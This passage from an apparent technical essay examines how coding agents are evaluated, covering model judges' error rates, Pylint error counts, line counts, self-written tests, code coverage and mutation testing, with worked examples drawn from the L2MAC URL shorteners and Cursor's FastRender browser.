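*J* also shows how much a judge blurs the differences between agents. If the judge makes errors at the same rate on every item, then

*judged coverage = share of missing features wrongly credited + J × true coverage*

The difference between two agents therefore shrinks by a factor of *J*. Suppose that one program has 20% of its features and another has 60%. A judge with Claude Opus 5.5's error rates would credit 77% of the missing features, so the programs would score

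*0.77 + 0.152 × 0.20 ≈ 80%*

*0.77 + 0.152 × 0.60 ≈ 86%*

A 40-point difference would shrink to 6 points. Results on an ordinary feature list should be better than this, because Cuadron and Gupta's pairs are much harder to judge than most feature-list items.

A missing feature or a stub, such as AutoGPT's `set_expiration_date`, leaves a visible gap. The wrong implementations in BOBA came from capable agents that had finished the request and declared it done, so most of the requested code was probably there. An implementation counted as wrong if it failed even one hidden test.

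For all but one of the models, the most common mistake was breaking something the request hadn't mentioned. A reviewer who checks the code against the request has little reason to look there. Other mistakes were leaving out part of the specification, using the wrong logic and writing unreachable code. The pairing also removes easy cases, because it keeps only requests that the same model got right in one attempt and wrong in another.

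Some of the reviewers' apparent errors may be faults in the specifications. A model wrote the specifications from the developers' tests and other models audited them, but people haven't yet reviewed them. If a specification leaves out something the tests require, sound code would count as wrong.

### Short programs with planted faults

Current models do far better on short programs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) asked six of them whether short Python and Java programs met a written requirement. Each correct program had a counterpart with a planted fault. When the models gave only a verdict, they rejected 3.7% of the correct programs and accepted 1.0% of the faulty ones, which gives a *J* of about 0.95.

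One of the faulty programs was supposed to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Claude Haiku traced the call for 35 and 21 to a call for 14 and 21, and identified that the next call would have the same two numbers again, so the program would never finish. The whole program was short enough to trace by hand with one input, but few features of a web application are that self-contained.

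The choice of models doesn't explain the difference between the two studies, because both tested GLM-5.3-Flash. It accepted 90.5% of the wrong implementations in BOBA. In Farrag's study, it can have accepted at most about 6% of the faulty programs, because the average across the six models was 1.0%.

Farrag also tested a prompt that asks for an explanation and a repair along with the verdict. It raised wrongful rejections from 3.7% to 5.9% and lowered wrongful acceptances from 1.0% to 0.8%. Other models checked the explanations and found that they identified the planted fault in 99.5% of the correct rejections. This gives some support for requiring a feature judge to give evidence for each feature it marks as present, although the increase in wrongful rejections could be larger on whole applications.

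The 5.9% rate of wrongful rejections depends on accurate labels. Under the benchmarks' original labels and scoring, the same prompt appeared to have a rate of 20.3%. Many programs labelled correct had real faults that the tests missed, partly because one benchmark's tests defined their checks but never ran them. Even after an audit of the labels, counterexamples exposed faults in 79 more programs. When a judge disagrees with the reference answer, the reference may be wrong, and the same is true of the engineers' answers in the L2MAC study.

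### Measuring agreement on whole programs

Some researchers have tried to improve judges by giving them tools. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), an early example, compares a tool-using judge with a plain model judge on 365 requirements from software tasks. In one comparison, on programs written by the agent OpenHands, the tool-using judge deviated from the human consensus by 0.27%, compared with 31.24% for the plain judge.

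The same study warns that simple agreement rates can mislead when agents meet few of the requirements. If a program meets 10% of them, a judge that always answers "not met" agrees with people 90% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

*ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build complete projects, compared its model judge with human experts. In deciding whether a submission broke an explicit requirement, the judge matched the majority of the experts 85.2% of the time. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.71, implying a chance agreement of about 49%. A judge that always answers no has a kappa of 0, so this judge was clearly doing more than guessing the common answer, but it still disagreed with the expert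 majority on about one decision in seven.

### Judges that run the program

The benchmark PRDBench, from *Automatically Benchmarking LLM Code Agents through Agent-driven Annotation and Evaluation* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has requirements documents for 50 Python projects and 1,262 checks in all. Each check gives the judge a command to run and an expected output. The judge is an agent that runs the unit tests, types simulated user input into the program, or compares the program's output files with reference files.

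Two people scored 282 of these checks by hand, on 16 programs. The judge gave the same score for 230 of them, or 81.56%. Its scores were off by one point on 9 checks and by two points on 43.

Agreement also ranged from 0% to 100% across projects. The judge works through a project's checks in sequence, so one mistake can affect the checks that follow. An average of 82% is reassuring for comparing agents over many projects, but it is a poor guide to how accurate the report on any one program is. The judge took about seven minutes and cost $2.68 per project, while a person needed half an hour to an hour.

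In PRDBench's standard setting, agents must follow a fixed interface, which makes judging easier. Fu and colleagues also ran a version in which agents could design their own interface, as in the L2MAC study. The top half of the ranking changed considerably, although they describe the ranking as fairly stable. OpenAI's Codex fell from first to fifth of the eight agents. Qwen Code rose from fourth to first, and its score increased from 39.6% to 61.1%. A simpler agent using the same model, Qwen3-Coder, rose from fifth to second.

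The judge also runs on Qwen3-Coder. It may have been lenient towards code from its own model, as some of the reviewers in BOBA were, or the fixed interface may have held those two agents back. The human check used the standard criteria, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

In a longer version of the paper, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the general-purpose judge with PRDJudge, a smaller model they had trained on records of earlier evaluations. PRDJudge agreed with people more than 90% of the time, but again only when the interface was fixed.

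### Simulated users

Another option is to replace the judge with a simulated user. The benchmark *ProjectEval* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) has 284 test cases covering 20 small projects. For a website, the test code opens a browser, clicks buttons and types into fields. For a command-line program, it enters commands and reads the output.

The test code still needs each program's page addresses and button names. Liu and colleagues get them by having the agent fill in a form once the program is finished, with details such as the address of the page that lists a user's tasks. They compare the form to a manual that a developer would write for users. This lets the agent design the program freely while the test code can still locate the pages and buttons.

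This method should catch the expiration fault in the URL shortener, because a simulated user who tried to set an expiration date would find nowhere to enter one. The human reviewers who checked the tests were also told to cover common-sense requirements such as login checks. A login check would have found the URL shortener's open administrators' page.

However, the form introduces its own errors. If the agent gives the wrong name for a button, the test fails even though the button works. In one printed log, GPT-4o gave a page's title as the location of its description. Some tests also depend on earlier ones, so one failure can make several working features look broken.

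Liu and colleagues wrote a reference solution for every project and confirmed that it passed all the tests. This shows that the tests accept one correct program per project, but not how often they fail a correct program with a different design or pass a faulty one. A comparison with human graders would answer those questions, but Liu and colleagues don't report one.

### Tests plus a verdict on each requirement

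*Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines tests with a model judge. Its benchmark, E2EDevBench, has 50 Python packages, and the agent receives only a requirements document for each. After the agent finishes, a second agent rewrites the original package's tests to fit the new program but can't change the program itself.

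The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then receives the test results, the code and the requirements, and marks each requirement as implemented or not. It does this three times, and a requirement counts only if the judge marks it as implemented every time.

The best agent met 53.5% of the requirements by this rule. This figure is conservative because split verdicts count against the agent. The published averages imply about 58.5 requirements per project, of which 31.3 received three positive verdicts, 16.1 received three negative ones, and about 11, or nearly a fifth, received mixed verdicts. If all the requirements with mixed verdicts had counted as implemented, the score would have been 72%.

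Three computer science graduate students independently judged 546 requirements from ten of the programs. The judge agreed with the individual students on 76–84% of the requirements, almost as often as the students agreed with one another (78–88%).

To interpret the judge's result, we need to know how often the students agreed with each other. An agreement rate of 80% would be poor if people agreed with one another 99% of the time, but it is good if they agree only 83% of the time. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) uses such a human baseline for model judges in software engineering, and reports the judges' agreement separately for items on which people agreed more or less. The L2MAC and PRDBench studies each used two human reviewers but do not report how often the two agreed.

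Zeng and colleagues also report correlations above 0.62 between the judge and each student. The L2MAC study's much higher figure, 0.976, measures something different. It compares percentages for whole programs, where errors can cancel out, while Zeng and colleagues compare yes-or-no verdicts on single requirements, where every disagreement counts.

The evidence on whether test results help a judge is mixed. In one study cited by Farrag, five of six reviewers rejected fewer acceptable changes after seeing the official test results, and two of them then made no mistakes. In another, telling two judges that all the tests had passed made no significant difference. E2EDevBench doesn't isolate the effect, since its judge always has the test results. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote the best agent's code, adapted the tests and gave the verdicts, so a blind spot in the model could affect all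 three.

Of the requirements that agents failed to meet, Zeng and colleagues found that 32.4% were entirely absent from the code and 6.4% were stubs. A careful judge could find both kinds by reading the code. Another 34.1% were implemented but behaved incorrectly, which is closer to the faults that reviewers missed in BOBA. More capable agents will probably leave fewer obvious gaps, so a larger share of their remaining faults will be hard to see.

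## Syntax errors and lines of code

The L2MAC study also counts errors and lines of code. Standard tools produce both counts in seconds without running the program, and repeating the counts with the same settings gives the same result. Both are therefore cheaper and more consistent than a model judge's feature count, but they are weak evidence of whether the program works.

### What Pylint counts as an error

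The L2MAC error count includes only the messages that Pylint classes as errors, a setting that takes the options `--disable=all --enable=E`. Holt and colleagues call the result the number of "syntactical errors", but Pylint's error category is broader than that. A true syntax error, such as a missing bracket, breaks Python's grammar, so Python can't read the file at all. The category also includes:

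- undefined names, where the code uses a variable or function that doesn't exist
- missing members, such as a call to `user_account.edit_url()` when the account class has no such function
- failed imports, where a file tries to load a package or another file that Pylint can't find
- wrong calls, where the code passes too many or too few inputs to a function.

Several of these messages show whether the files fit together, so the syntax error count covers more than syntax. This helps in judging an agent that may have forgotten what it wrote earlier.

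Pylint's error total can understate the number of mistakes. Pylint has to parse a file before it can check the rest of the code, so a file with a missing bracket gets one error message even if it has many other faults. Adding the bracket could then raise the count from, say, one to ten.

Pylint reports an error wherever a program imports a package that isn't installed on the machine running Pylint, even if the program is correct. One of AutoGPT's printed URL shorteners uses the web framework Flask and a time zone package but includes no list of packages to install, so whoever checks it has to work out the list from the code. A missing package can also hide real errors, because Pylint can't check whether the program uses that package correctly.

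A single bad program can dominate an average. In a side experiment on the URL shortener, GPT-4 alone averaged 3.75 errors per program, with a 95% interval of ±10.9. The caption gives five runs, but five whole numbers can't average 3.75. With four runs, the only error counts that fit both the average and the interval are 0, 0, 1 and 14, so one program had 14 of the 15 errors. Reporting that two of the four programs had no errors would be more informative.

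### No errors and no working features

AutoGPT's URL shorteners averaged exactly zero syntax errors, so none of those in the results had any. But in the example that Holt and colleagues print in full, 12 of the 16 functions are stubs, including those for creating an account, editing a link and viewing analytics, and all the administrator functions.

The other four functions don't make a working program. One sets up the click tracker, whose own functions are stubs. Another generates a random six-character code. The function that shortens an address can't get past the empty validity check mentioned earlier. Even with a working check, it wouldn't save the link, because it has only a comment where that code should be. The redirect function also has only a comment where it should look up the original address.

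The program has no web pages either, and none of the 17 features works. Its main file creates a URL shortener object and stops, so anyone who runs it sees no output and no error message.

Pylint doesn't report any of this as an error. Empty functions are legal in Python, and programmers often use them as placeholders. Pylint does report an error when code stores the result of a function that never returns a value, but AutoGPT's program uses the result of the address check directly in an `if` statement, which doesn't trigger that error.

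A missing feature causes an error only if other code tries to use it. The Code-L2MAC program has no function for editing links, but this causes no error because nothing calls one. An agent can therefore keep its error count low by writing very little. On an event-planning task, AutoGPT's programs averaged 24 lines, no errors and no passing tests.

Dividing errors by program length only partly corrects for this. GPT-4 alone averaged 3.75 errors in 106 lines on the microblog, or about 35 per thousand lines. An agent could halve that rate by adding 106 lines of error-free code.

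### From parsing to correct behaviour

A program has to get through several stages before its features can work, and an error count mostly covers the early ones.

| Stage | What must happen | Example of a failure | Does Pylint's error count show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | Python can read every file | A missing bracket | Yes |
| Imports | Each file can load the packages and other files it needs | Two files that each need the other to load first | Not this one, though it shows missing packages |
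| Starts | The main program runs without crashing | The program needs a settings file that doesn't exist | Rarely |
| Behaves correctly | The results match the specification | An expired link redirects visitors to an error message | Rarely |

The circular import in the second row comes from RealBench, where Li and colleagues found a generated project that couldn't start because of it. Pylint classes circular imports as refactoring suggestions, so the L2MAC settings would have hidden it.

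RealBench has three measures that roughly follow these stages. The completion rate is the share of planned classes, functions and methods that the model generated. The execution pass rate is the share that ran successfully, and the test pass rate is the share of tests passed. When GPT-4o wrote the repositories file by file, it averaged 91% for completion, 59% for execution and 16% for tests across the four size groups.

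Li and colleagues summarise the best averages as 91.18%, 45.00% and 19.39%. The middle figure doesn't match their detailed results, where Claude Sonnet 4 averages about 63%. For one model and size group, the reported share of components that ran (57%) is also higher than the share that existed (35%). These discrepancies make the exact rates somewhat uncertain, but they are too small to explain the fall from completion to passing tests.

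Syntax and indentation errors made up only 9.1% of the errors that Li and colleagues recorded when they ran the tests. More than half (54.3%) were assertion errors, which usually meant that the code ran but gave the wrong result. Another 14.3% were type errors, often because a function's inputs differed from those in the design. Pylint can find some type errors if the faulty call is in the files it checks, but it can't check whether the code gives the result a test requires.

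These models were from 2024 and 2025 and wrote their code without running it. Current agents normally run their programs as they work, so they can find and fix many of the early failures. An error count would probably have missed the hundreds of failed *GameSWE* attempts whose code loaded and ran.

Some evidence also suggests that the results of broader static checks don't correlate with correctness. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, cites an analysis of Java code by Sonar, which sells code-checking software. Sonar found "no direct correlation" between how often a model's code passed its tests and how many issues the passing code contained. Kadam treats this as weaker evidence because it comes from a vendor.

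Error counts are still useful as a quick first filter. If a file doesn't parse, there is little point in having a judge count the features that depend on it. A sensible order is to install the packages, run the checker, try to start the program, and then test its behaviour. A clean result at one step shows only that the next is worth doing. A clean checker result is even weaker evidence if the agent saw the checker's messages while working, as Code-L2MAC did.

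### What counts as a line

A codebase's line count depends on whether it includes blank lines, comments and tests, and Holt and colleagues give no rule for these. In one of the URL shorteners they print, the function that deletes a link has three lines of working code below a description that is longer than the code. That function could count as three lines or more than six, depending on the rule.

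The instructions to the agent also affect the line count. Code-L2MAC's prompt required a comment on the purpose of each function and asked for tests, both of which make a program longer. It also asked for "the minimal code necessary to achieve the task", so a high line count was not the aim.

A line count can include many lines that the agent didn't write. Package managers generate long lists of exact version numbers, and an agent may copy a whole outside library into the project. When an agent changes an existing program, someone else may have written nearly all the lines. Holt and colleagues asked Code-L2MAC to add a button to an existing dashboard application, and report that the result had 165,812 lines of code. For a task like this, the number of lines added, changed and deleted would measure the agent's work far better.

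A useful report would give separate line counts for program code, tests, comments, generated files and copied libraries, and state whether they include blank lines.

### More lines without more features

In the main L2MAC results, the method that wrote the most code also implemented the most features, but a follow-up experiment in the same study gives a reason to doubt that longer programs are better. Holt and colleagues removed some of Code-L2MAC's limits, including the maximum of ten steps in its plan, and reran it on the chat application.

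| Version | Lines of code | Feature coverage, % | Own tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-L2MAC | 374 ± 123 | 59.4 ± 25.9 | 18.8 ± 9.1 |
| Code-L2MAC-Large | 1,030 ± 41 | 53.3 ± 19 | 5.7 ± 13.7 |

The larger version wrote 2.75 times as much code as the standard version but had slightly lower feature coverage. It wrote about 100 lines per credited feature on the 19-item list, compared with 33 for the standard version.

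The intervals overlap too much to show that the extra code did harm. The larger version also seems to have been run three times, although the caption says ten. Ten whole-number error counts can't average 0.333, while three runs with 0, 0 and 1 errors give exactly the published average and interval. The experiment shows that the system could write a thousand lines, but provides no evidence that the extra lines added features.

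A shorter program can also implement nearly as many features. When Holt and colleagues removed the summaries that Code-L2MAC passes from one step to the next, the URL shorteners it built shrank from 330 lines to 274, and feature coverage fell only from 91.6% to 89.4%.

Line counts can, however, reveal an implausible feature score. The judge credited AutoGPT's event planners with an average of 35.7% of the features, or 10 of the 28 on the list. The planners averaged only 24 lines of code, fewer than three per credited feature, and the list includes venue booking, vendor messaging and secure payments. GPT-4 on its own wrote about three times as much code but was credited with only 9.2% of the features. Such a mismatch is a good reason to check the judge's count against the code by hand.

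### Shorter functions, more repetition

Comparisons with human code don't show that either longer or shorter code is better. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, compared 787,562 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C. Each pair consisted of a human-written function from an open-source project and a version that an AI model wrote from that function's description. The AI functions had roughly half as many branches and executable lines as the human ones.

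Shorter code is usually easier to read, but it may also leave out error handling or unusual cases. A human-written function may have gained code for these over years of use, and its description might not mention all of it. Static checks found more repetitive problems in the AI code than in the human code, such as inputs that a function never uses. In Python and Java, the AI code also had more security findings, and they were more severe, but in C the human code had more high-severity findings.

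Improta and colleagues then tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks from a set chosen because they tend to produce faulty code. Static checks, which covered much more than Pylint's error category, found defects in its answers to about two thirds of the tasks. Whether a program looks clean or faulty can therefore depend on the checker's settings.

Improta and colleagues studied functions that a model wrote once, but agents also have to extend programs they wrote earlier. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives new requirements and has to extend its own earlier code to meet them. For example, a code search tool first handles only Python files, then two more languages, and later has to find structural patterns and correct them. Hidden tests check each version's external behaviour,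 so the agent can organise the code as it likes.

Orlanski and colleagues measure how much of the code is redundant:

*verbosity = lines that are wasteful or duplicated ÷ all lines*

A line is wasteful if it matches one of 137 patterns, such as a variable that the code uses only once. It is duplicated if it belongs to a block with the same structure as another block. Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated, so a short program can be more verbose than a long one.

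A second measure, structural erosion, shows how much of the program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions. Each function gets a weight:

*weight = number of independent paths through the function × √(lines in the function)*

*erosion = weight of functions with more than 10 paths ÷ weight of all functions*

Suppose a program has one function with 20 paths and 100 lines, and ten small functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The large function has a weight of 20 × √100 = 200. Each small one has a weight of 4 × √25 = 20, for a total of 200. Erosion is 200 ÷ 400 = 50%, and every later change to the large function will be difficult.

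The agents' code averaged 44% verbosity and 68% erosion across all checkpoints, compared with 19% and 34% in 473 human-written Python repositories. As the agents extended their code, verbosity rose in 75.5% of the checkpoint series and erosion in 77%. In one case, the main function in Claude Opus 4.7's code grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. It handled seven command options with seven near-identical pairs of branches, where one shared helper function would have been enough.

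The comparison with people isn't entirely fair. Orlanski and colleagues based the wasteful patterns partly on verbose code they had seen agents write, so the patterns may match agents' habits more often than human ones. The human repositories also did different jobs from the agents' code. But the increase over time came almost entirely from duplication, which doesn't depend on those patterns.

Verbosity and correctness can also vary separately. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 both passed every test at 10.7% of the checkpoints, but their verbosity was 33% and 51%, respectively. GPT-5.5 had the best results on all three measures, passing 14.8% of the checkpoints with 32% verbosity and 49% erosion. When its prompt warned against verbose code, verbosity and erosion both fell to 21%, below the human average, but the share of checkpoints it passed also fell, to 9.2%. The same prompt made GPT-5.3 Codex's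 code tidier without changing its pass rate.

Newer models have since replaced all of these. Kadam tested thirteen current models on several benchmarks, including SlopCodeBench, and found that more capable models generally wrote more maintainable code. The 2026 model percentages will therefore soon be out of date, but duplication is still worth measuring separately because code length does not reliably indicate quality.

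### A browser known for its line count

In January 2026 Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, announced that a large group of agents had built a web browser, FastRender, from scratch. The project attracted attention partly for its size. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that it "kind of works" in a post that got more than 6 million views, according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

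Published line counts for the browser differ widely. Cursor's article gave "over 1 million lines of code across 1,000 files". Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, put it at about 1.6 million. Red Hot Cyber's *A working browser built with AI using 3 million lines of code* (2026) reported Truell's figure of three million. The project was still growing, and the counts may have included different files. The agents had also copied an existing page layout library, Taffy, into the project and modified it, so counting every file would overstate how much code they wrote.

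Two days after Cursor's article appeared, a developer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build the browser, FastRender, but the build failed with 34 errors and 94 warnings. The developer also checked the last 100 commits (saved changes) and found none that built cleanly (embedding-shapes, 2026, *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). FastRender is written in Rust, whose compiler produces a program only if the code has no errors, so this version of the browser couldn't start, whereas a Python program with 34 Pylint errors might.

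A week later, Cursor's engineer Wilson Lin showed the browser loading Wikipedia, CNN and a GitHub page. Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, describes the pages as usable, if a little slow. JavaScript didn't work because an agent had switched it off while other agents were still building that part.

Lin said the compiler errors were a deliberate trade-off. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were working at once and, he believed, making thousands of commits an hour. Requiring every commit to build would have slowed them down, so the system allowed small errors that agents usually fixed a few commits later. He called this "a stable rate of errors". At the peak rate, 100 commits could cover only a few minutes of work, although the last 100 may have come more slowly.

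Both accounts can be true, since the browser could fail to build at one commit and load web pages at another. An error count describes one version of a project, so anyone who publishes it should name the version. Cursor's article did not name a version that was known to build. Doing so would have let outsiders check its claims more easily than a line count did.

embedding-shapes then spent three days building another browser with a single agent, OpenAI's Codex. It came to 20,000 lines of Rust and displayed web pages without any outside Rust libraries, though it relied on the operating system to draw text and images. FastRender was about 80 times as long by Willison's count. The two projects had different aims, and FastRender included work on its own JavaScript engine, so this doesn't show that 79 of every 80 lines were unnecessary. It does show that displaying web pages doesn't take a million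 lines.

Line counts are more useful for estimating how long a program will take to review. If a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour, the average Code-L2MAC chat application would take about an hour and a quarter, and the 20,000-line browser about 67 hours. FastRender's 1.6 million lines would take more than 5,300 hours, or over two and a half years of full-time work.

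## What self-written tests check

Of the four L2MAC scores, only the number of passing self-written tests involves running the agent's code. Tests can therefore catch faults that a static checker or a line count would miss. How many they catch depends on which cases their author chose to test and which results the author believed were correct.

### Input, action and expected result

Programmers usually write a unit test in three steps, called Arrange, Act and Assert. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, use these steps to sort the weaknesses of model-written tests. The test prepares an input, performs an action with it, and compares the outcome with an expected result. Here is a slightly simplified test of expired links from one of Code-L2MAC's URL shorteners:

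```python
link = shortener.generate_short_url(url, yesterday)   # input
result = shortener.get_original_url(link)             # action
assert result == 'Error: This URL has expired'        # expected result
```

The test passes if the lookup returns exactly the text in the last line. A pass shows that, for this one input, the code does what the test's author expected. If the test fails, the code's output doesn't match the expectation, and either the code or the expectation could be wrong.

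When the same agent writes the code and its tests, a misreading of the specification can affect both. The microblog task allows posts of up to 280 characters. Suppose the agent takes this to mean fewer than 280. Its code rejects a post of exactly 280 characters, and its test checks for that rejection. The test passes although the limit is wrong, and more tests based on the same reading would pass too.

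Misread requirements are easier to catch when someone other than the agent writes the tests. Suppose an agent misreads 10% of the features and tests each one according to its own reading. If the code does what the agent intended, every test passes even though 10% of the features are wrong. If someone else writes the tests and independently misreads 10% of the features, both would misread only 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the features, so at most 1% would be wrong and still pass. The real figure would probably be higher, because vague wording tends to mislead different readers in the same way.

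An agent can also take the expected result from the code instead of the specification, for example by running a function and copying its output into the test. Such a test will pass at first even if the function is wrong. Earlier studies cited in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) found that models base tests on faulty code they are shown, and that their tests inherit mistakes from code the models wrote themselves.

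### The tests of one URL shortener

The L2MAC appendix includes the program with the expired-link test, together with its tests. One test file sends the web application twelve requests, one for each web address the application offers. Each test checks only the status code, a number the server sends with its reply. Ten tests pass if the code is 200 (success), and two pass if it is 404 ("not found").

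The table shows three tests from this file and three others that call the program's functions directly.

| Test | Expected result | What the test misses |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a link through the web | Status 200 | The reply is "URL does not exist", which also has status 200 |
| Open a short link through the web | Status 404 for an unknown link | The test never opens a real link |
| View a link's statistics through the web | Status 404 for an unknown link | The test never requests real statistics |
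| Look up an expired link directly | An error message as text | The web application redirects visitors to that text |
| List all links for an administrator directly | An empty list | The list stays empty whatever links exist |
| Edit a link directly | The message "URL edited successfully" | The test never checks whether the link changed |

The web test for editing tries to replace `old_url` with `new_url` in an account that has no links. The program correctly finds nothing to replace and returns an error message. Flask, the program's web framework, sends status 200 with any text unless the code sets another status, so the test passes even though the edit failed.

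The direct test of editing writes a link straight into the account's internal data, because nothing in the printed program adds a first link to an account. It then checks only the message that comes back. An analytics test in the same file writes links in a different format. Both tests pass because each supplies the data it needs, but the analytics function would return nothing for a link in the editing test's format.

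The expired-link test shows how code and its test can share an error. When a link has expired, the agent's code returns a message as ordinary text, and the test passes only if it receives exactly that text. The web application treats the message as an address, which is the fault described earlier. Returning nothing for an expired link would fix the fault but make this test fail.

The administrator's page has its own list of links, which the printed code never connects to the URL shortener's list. The test passes because an empty list is correct for a new program, but the page would stay empty however many links were shortened.

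The largest gap is that none of the twelve web addresses creates a short link. A function for this exists, and a test calls it directly, but the program as printed gives visitors no way to use it. No test fails, because none creates a short link through the web. A program that returned "ok" at ten addresses and "not found" at the other two would pass all twelve web tests.

The test for one of AutoGPT's URL shorteners has a similar gap. It opens an unknown link and expects status 404, which the code is written to return. For an existing link, the code compares the expiration date, which is stored as text or left empty, with a date object. Python can't make that comparison, so opening any existing link causes an error.

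### Why the number of passes misleads

Current agents differ greatly in how many tests they write. In the study by Pasternak and colleagues, Claude Code wrote roughly five times as many tests as Codex for the same projects, so a raw count would put it far ahead, even though the two reached comparable code coverage.

A count of passes also leaves out failures. The L2MAC appendix gives both numbers, so a reader can calculate pass rates. For GPT-4 alone, the averages imply rates of 21% on the URL shortener, 63% on the microblog and 37% on the chat application. The rates for AutoGPT are 0%, 0% and 15%. If Holt and colleagues had also printed both numbers in their main table, the mislabelled figures there would have been easier to notice.

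Reporting only the share of tests that pass has a different weakness, since an agent that writes one trivial test can score 100%. Code-L2MAC's shares were 100%, 96% and 100%, but its control loop was designed to produce a high pass rate by sending failing tests back to the model for repair, and the instructions allowed the model to rewrite those tests.

An agent's new tests may not run the code it has just written. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from five coding agents. Of those that changed program code, 49.6% also changed tests. For merged requests that changed both, the researchers ran each project's tests with and without the agent's test changes and measured how many of the added lines ran.

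The agents' tests raised average coverage of the new lines from 70.5% to 86.1% in Java and from 24.8% to 34.5% in Python, but only 35.9% of the Java requests and 22.5% of the Python ones showed any gain. Among the requests without a gain, existing tests already covered all the new lines in 42.2% of the Java ones and only 8% of the Python ones. Another 74.8% of the Python requests without a gain added tests that didn't reach the uncovered lines, though each of those tests would still add to a count of passes.

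### Code coverage

Code coverage, the percentage of program lines that run during the tests, can be used to grade the tests themselves. It shows which lines no test runs, and a fault in one of those lines can't make any test fail. Holt and colleagues report it for three more applications.

| Application | Method | Feature coverage, % | Own tests passed | Code coverage, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | GPT-4 alone | 21.6 | 3.15 | 97.5 |
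| | AutoGPT | 39.2 | 1.3 | 9.8 |
| | Code-L2MAC | 82.0 | 24.6 | 94.2 |
| Event planner | GPT-4 alone | 9.2 | 1.75 | 88.7 |
| | AutoGPT | 35.7 | 0 | 0 |
| | Code-L2MAC | 83.0 | 25.6 | 97.1 |
| Finance tracker | GPT-4 alone | 26.2 | 2.13 | 93.1 |
| | AutoGPT | 32.9 | 0 | 0 |
| | Code-L2MAC | 62.0 | 12.0 | 90.5 |

GPT-4 alone had higher code coverage than Code-L2MAC on two of the three applications, although the judge counted far fewer features in its code. About three tests were enough to run nearly all the code in a recipe application that had a fifth of the required features.

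The figures may also be somewhat too high. Holt and colleagues don't say whether they excluded test files from the line count. Nearly every line of a test file runs when the tests do, so including those files would raise the percentage, especially for short programs.

Even full coverage shows only that the lines ran. The following example has five lines of code, two in the program and three in its test:

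```python
def is_expired(now, expiry):
    return now > expiry

def test_is_expired():
    assert is_expired(now=9, expiry=5)
    assert is_expired(now=7, expiry=5)
```

Both checks pass, and they run both lines of the program, so code coverage is 100%. If someone changes `>` to `!=` ("is not equal to"), the checks still pass, because 9 and 7 both differ from 5. But the program now treats a link that expires tomorrow as already expired, so almost every working link would stop working.

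### Mutation score

Planting faults like this one is called mutation testing. A tool makes many small changes to the program, one at a time, and runs the tests after each. A changed program is a mutant, and the tests "kill" it if at least one of them fails:

*mutation score = 100 × (mutants killed ÷ mutants tested)*

Suppose the tool makes three mutants of `is_expired` by replacing `>` with `<`, `!=` and `>=` in turn. The tests kill only the first, so they score 33%. Adding a check that a link with an expiry of 5 hasn't expired at time 3 would also kill the second and raise the score to 67%.

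The third mutant differs from the original only at the exact moment of expiry. The URL shortener's specification doesn't define what should happen then, so either version could be correct. A mutant can therefore survive because of a gap in the specification rather than a gap in the tests.

The tests for the link-editing function in the printed URL shortener run every line of it, but their checks are weak. If someone deleted the line that saves the new address, the function would still remove the old address and return "URL edited successfully". The user would lose the link, but all the tests would still pass.

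Pasternak and colleagues use a cruder change to find tests that check almost nothing. They replace every function body with a stub and label any test that still passes as vacuous. The URL shortener's twelve web tests wouldn't count as vacuous, because Flask reports an error when a function returns nothing, so the status would no longer be 200 or 404. A test can therefore fail when the code is removed even if it doesn't check whether the code was correct.

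Mutation testing, like code coverage, starts from the existing program and doesn't use the specification. A test that requires the wrong result can therefore kill mutants as well as one that requires the right result. The expired-link test would kill a mutant that removed the expiry check, even though the text it requires sends visitors to a false address.

### How agents' tests compare with human ones

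By these measures, current agents often write better test suites than people do. Pasternak and colleagues collected 240 open-source projects of up to 10,000 lines of code, 80 each in Python, C++ and Rust. They removed the human-written tests and renamed parts of the code to make the originals harder to recall. They then asked Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and Cursor with Grok 4.6 to write new tests. The agents could run their tests but had no internet access.

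On average, all three agents' suites killed more mutants than the human suites. They also ran more of the program's lines and covered more of the important behaviours and edge cases listed by a separate model. The agents did best in Python and worst in C++.

The agents' advantage over human-written tests shrank as the projects grew. On projects with 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex's test suites were about as good as the human ones, and only Claude Code's remained far ahead. Much of the advantage came from writing more tests. Each human test covered 8.5 program lines on average, compared with 11.6 for Codex, 3.7 for Cursor and 2.2 for Claude Code. Claude Code took 8.5 times as long as Codex for each mutant killed.

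These agents tested programs that other people had written and that already passed a human-written test suite, so the results show how well agents write tests, but not how often an agent's tests share the errors in its own new code.

The same study found that agents were less reliable at adapting existing tests, which E2EDevBench also uses an agent to do. The agents received a C++ project, its tests and a Rust translation of the program, and had to translate the tests into Rust. The original human tests killed 55.9% of mutants on average, while the translated suites killed between 48.9% and 51.4%. In 55% of the projects, the translated suite killed fewer mutants than the original.

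### Real bugs

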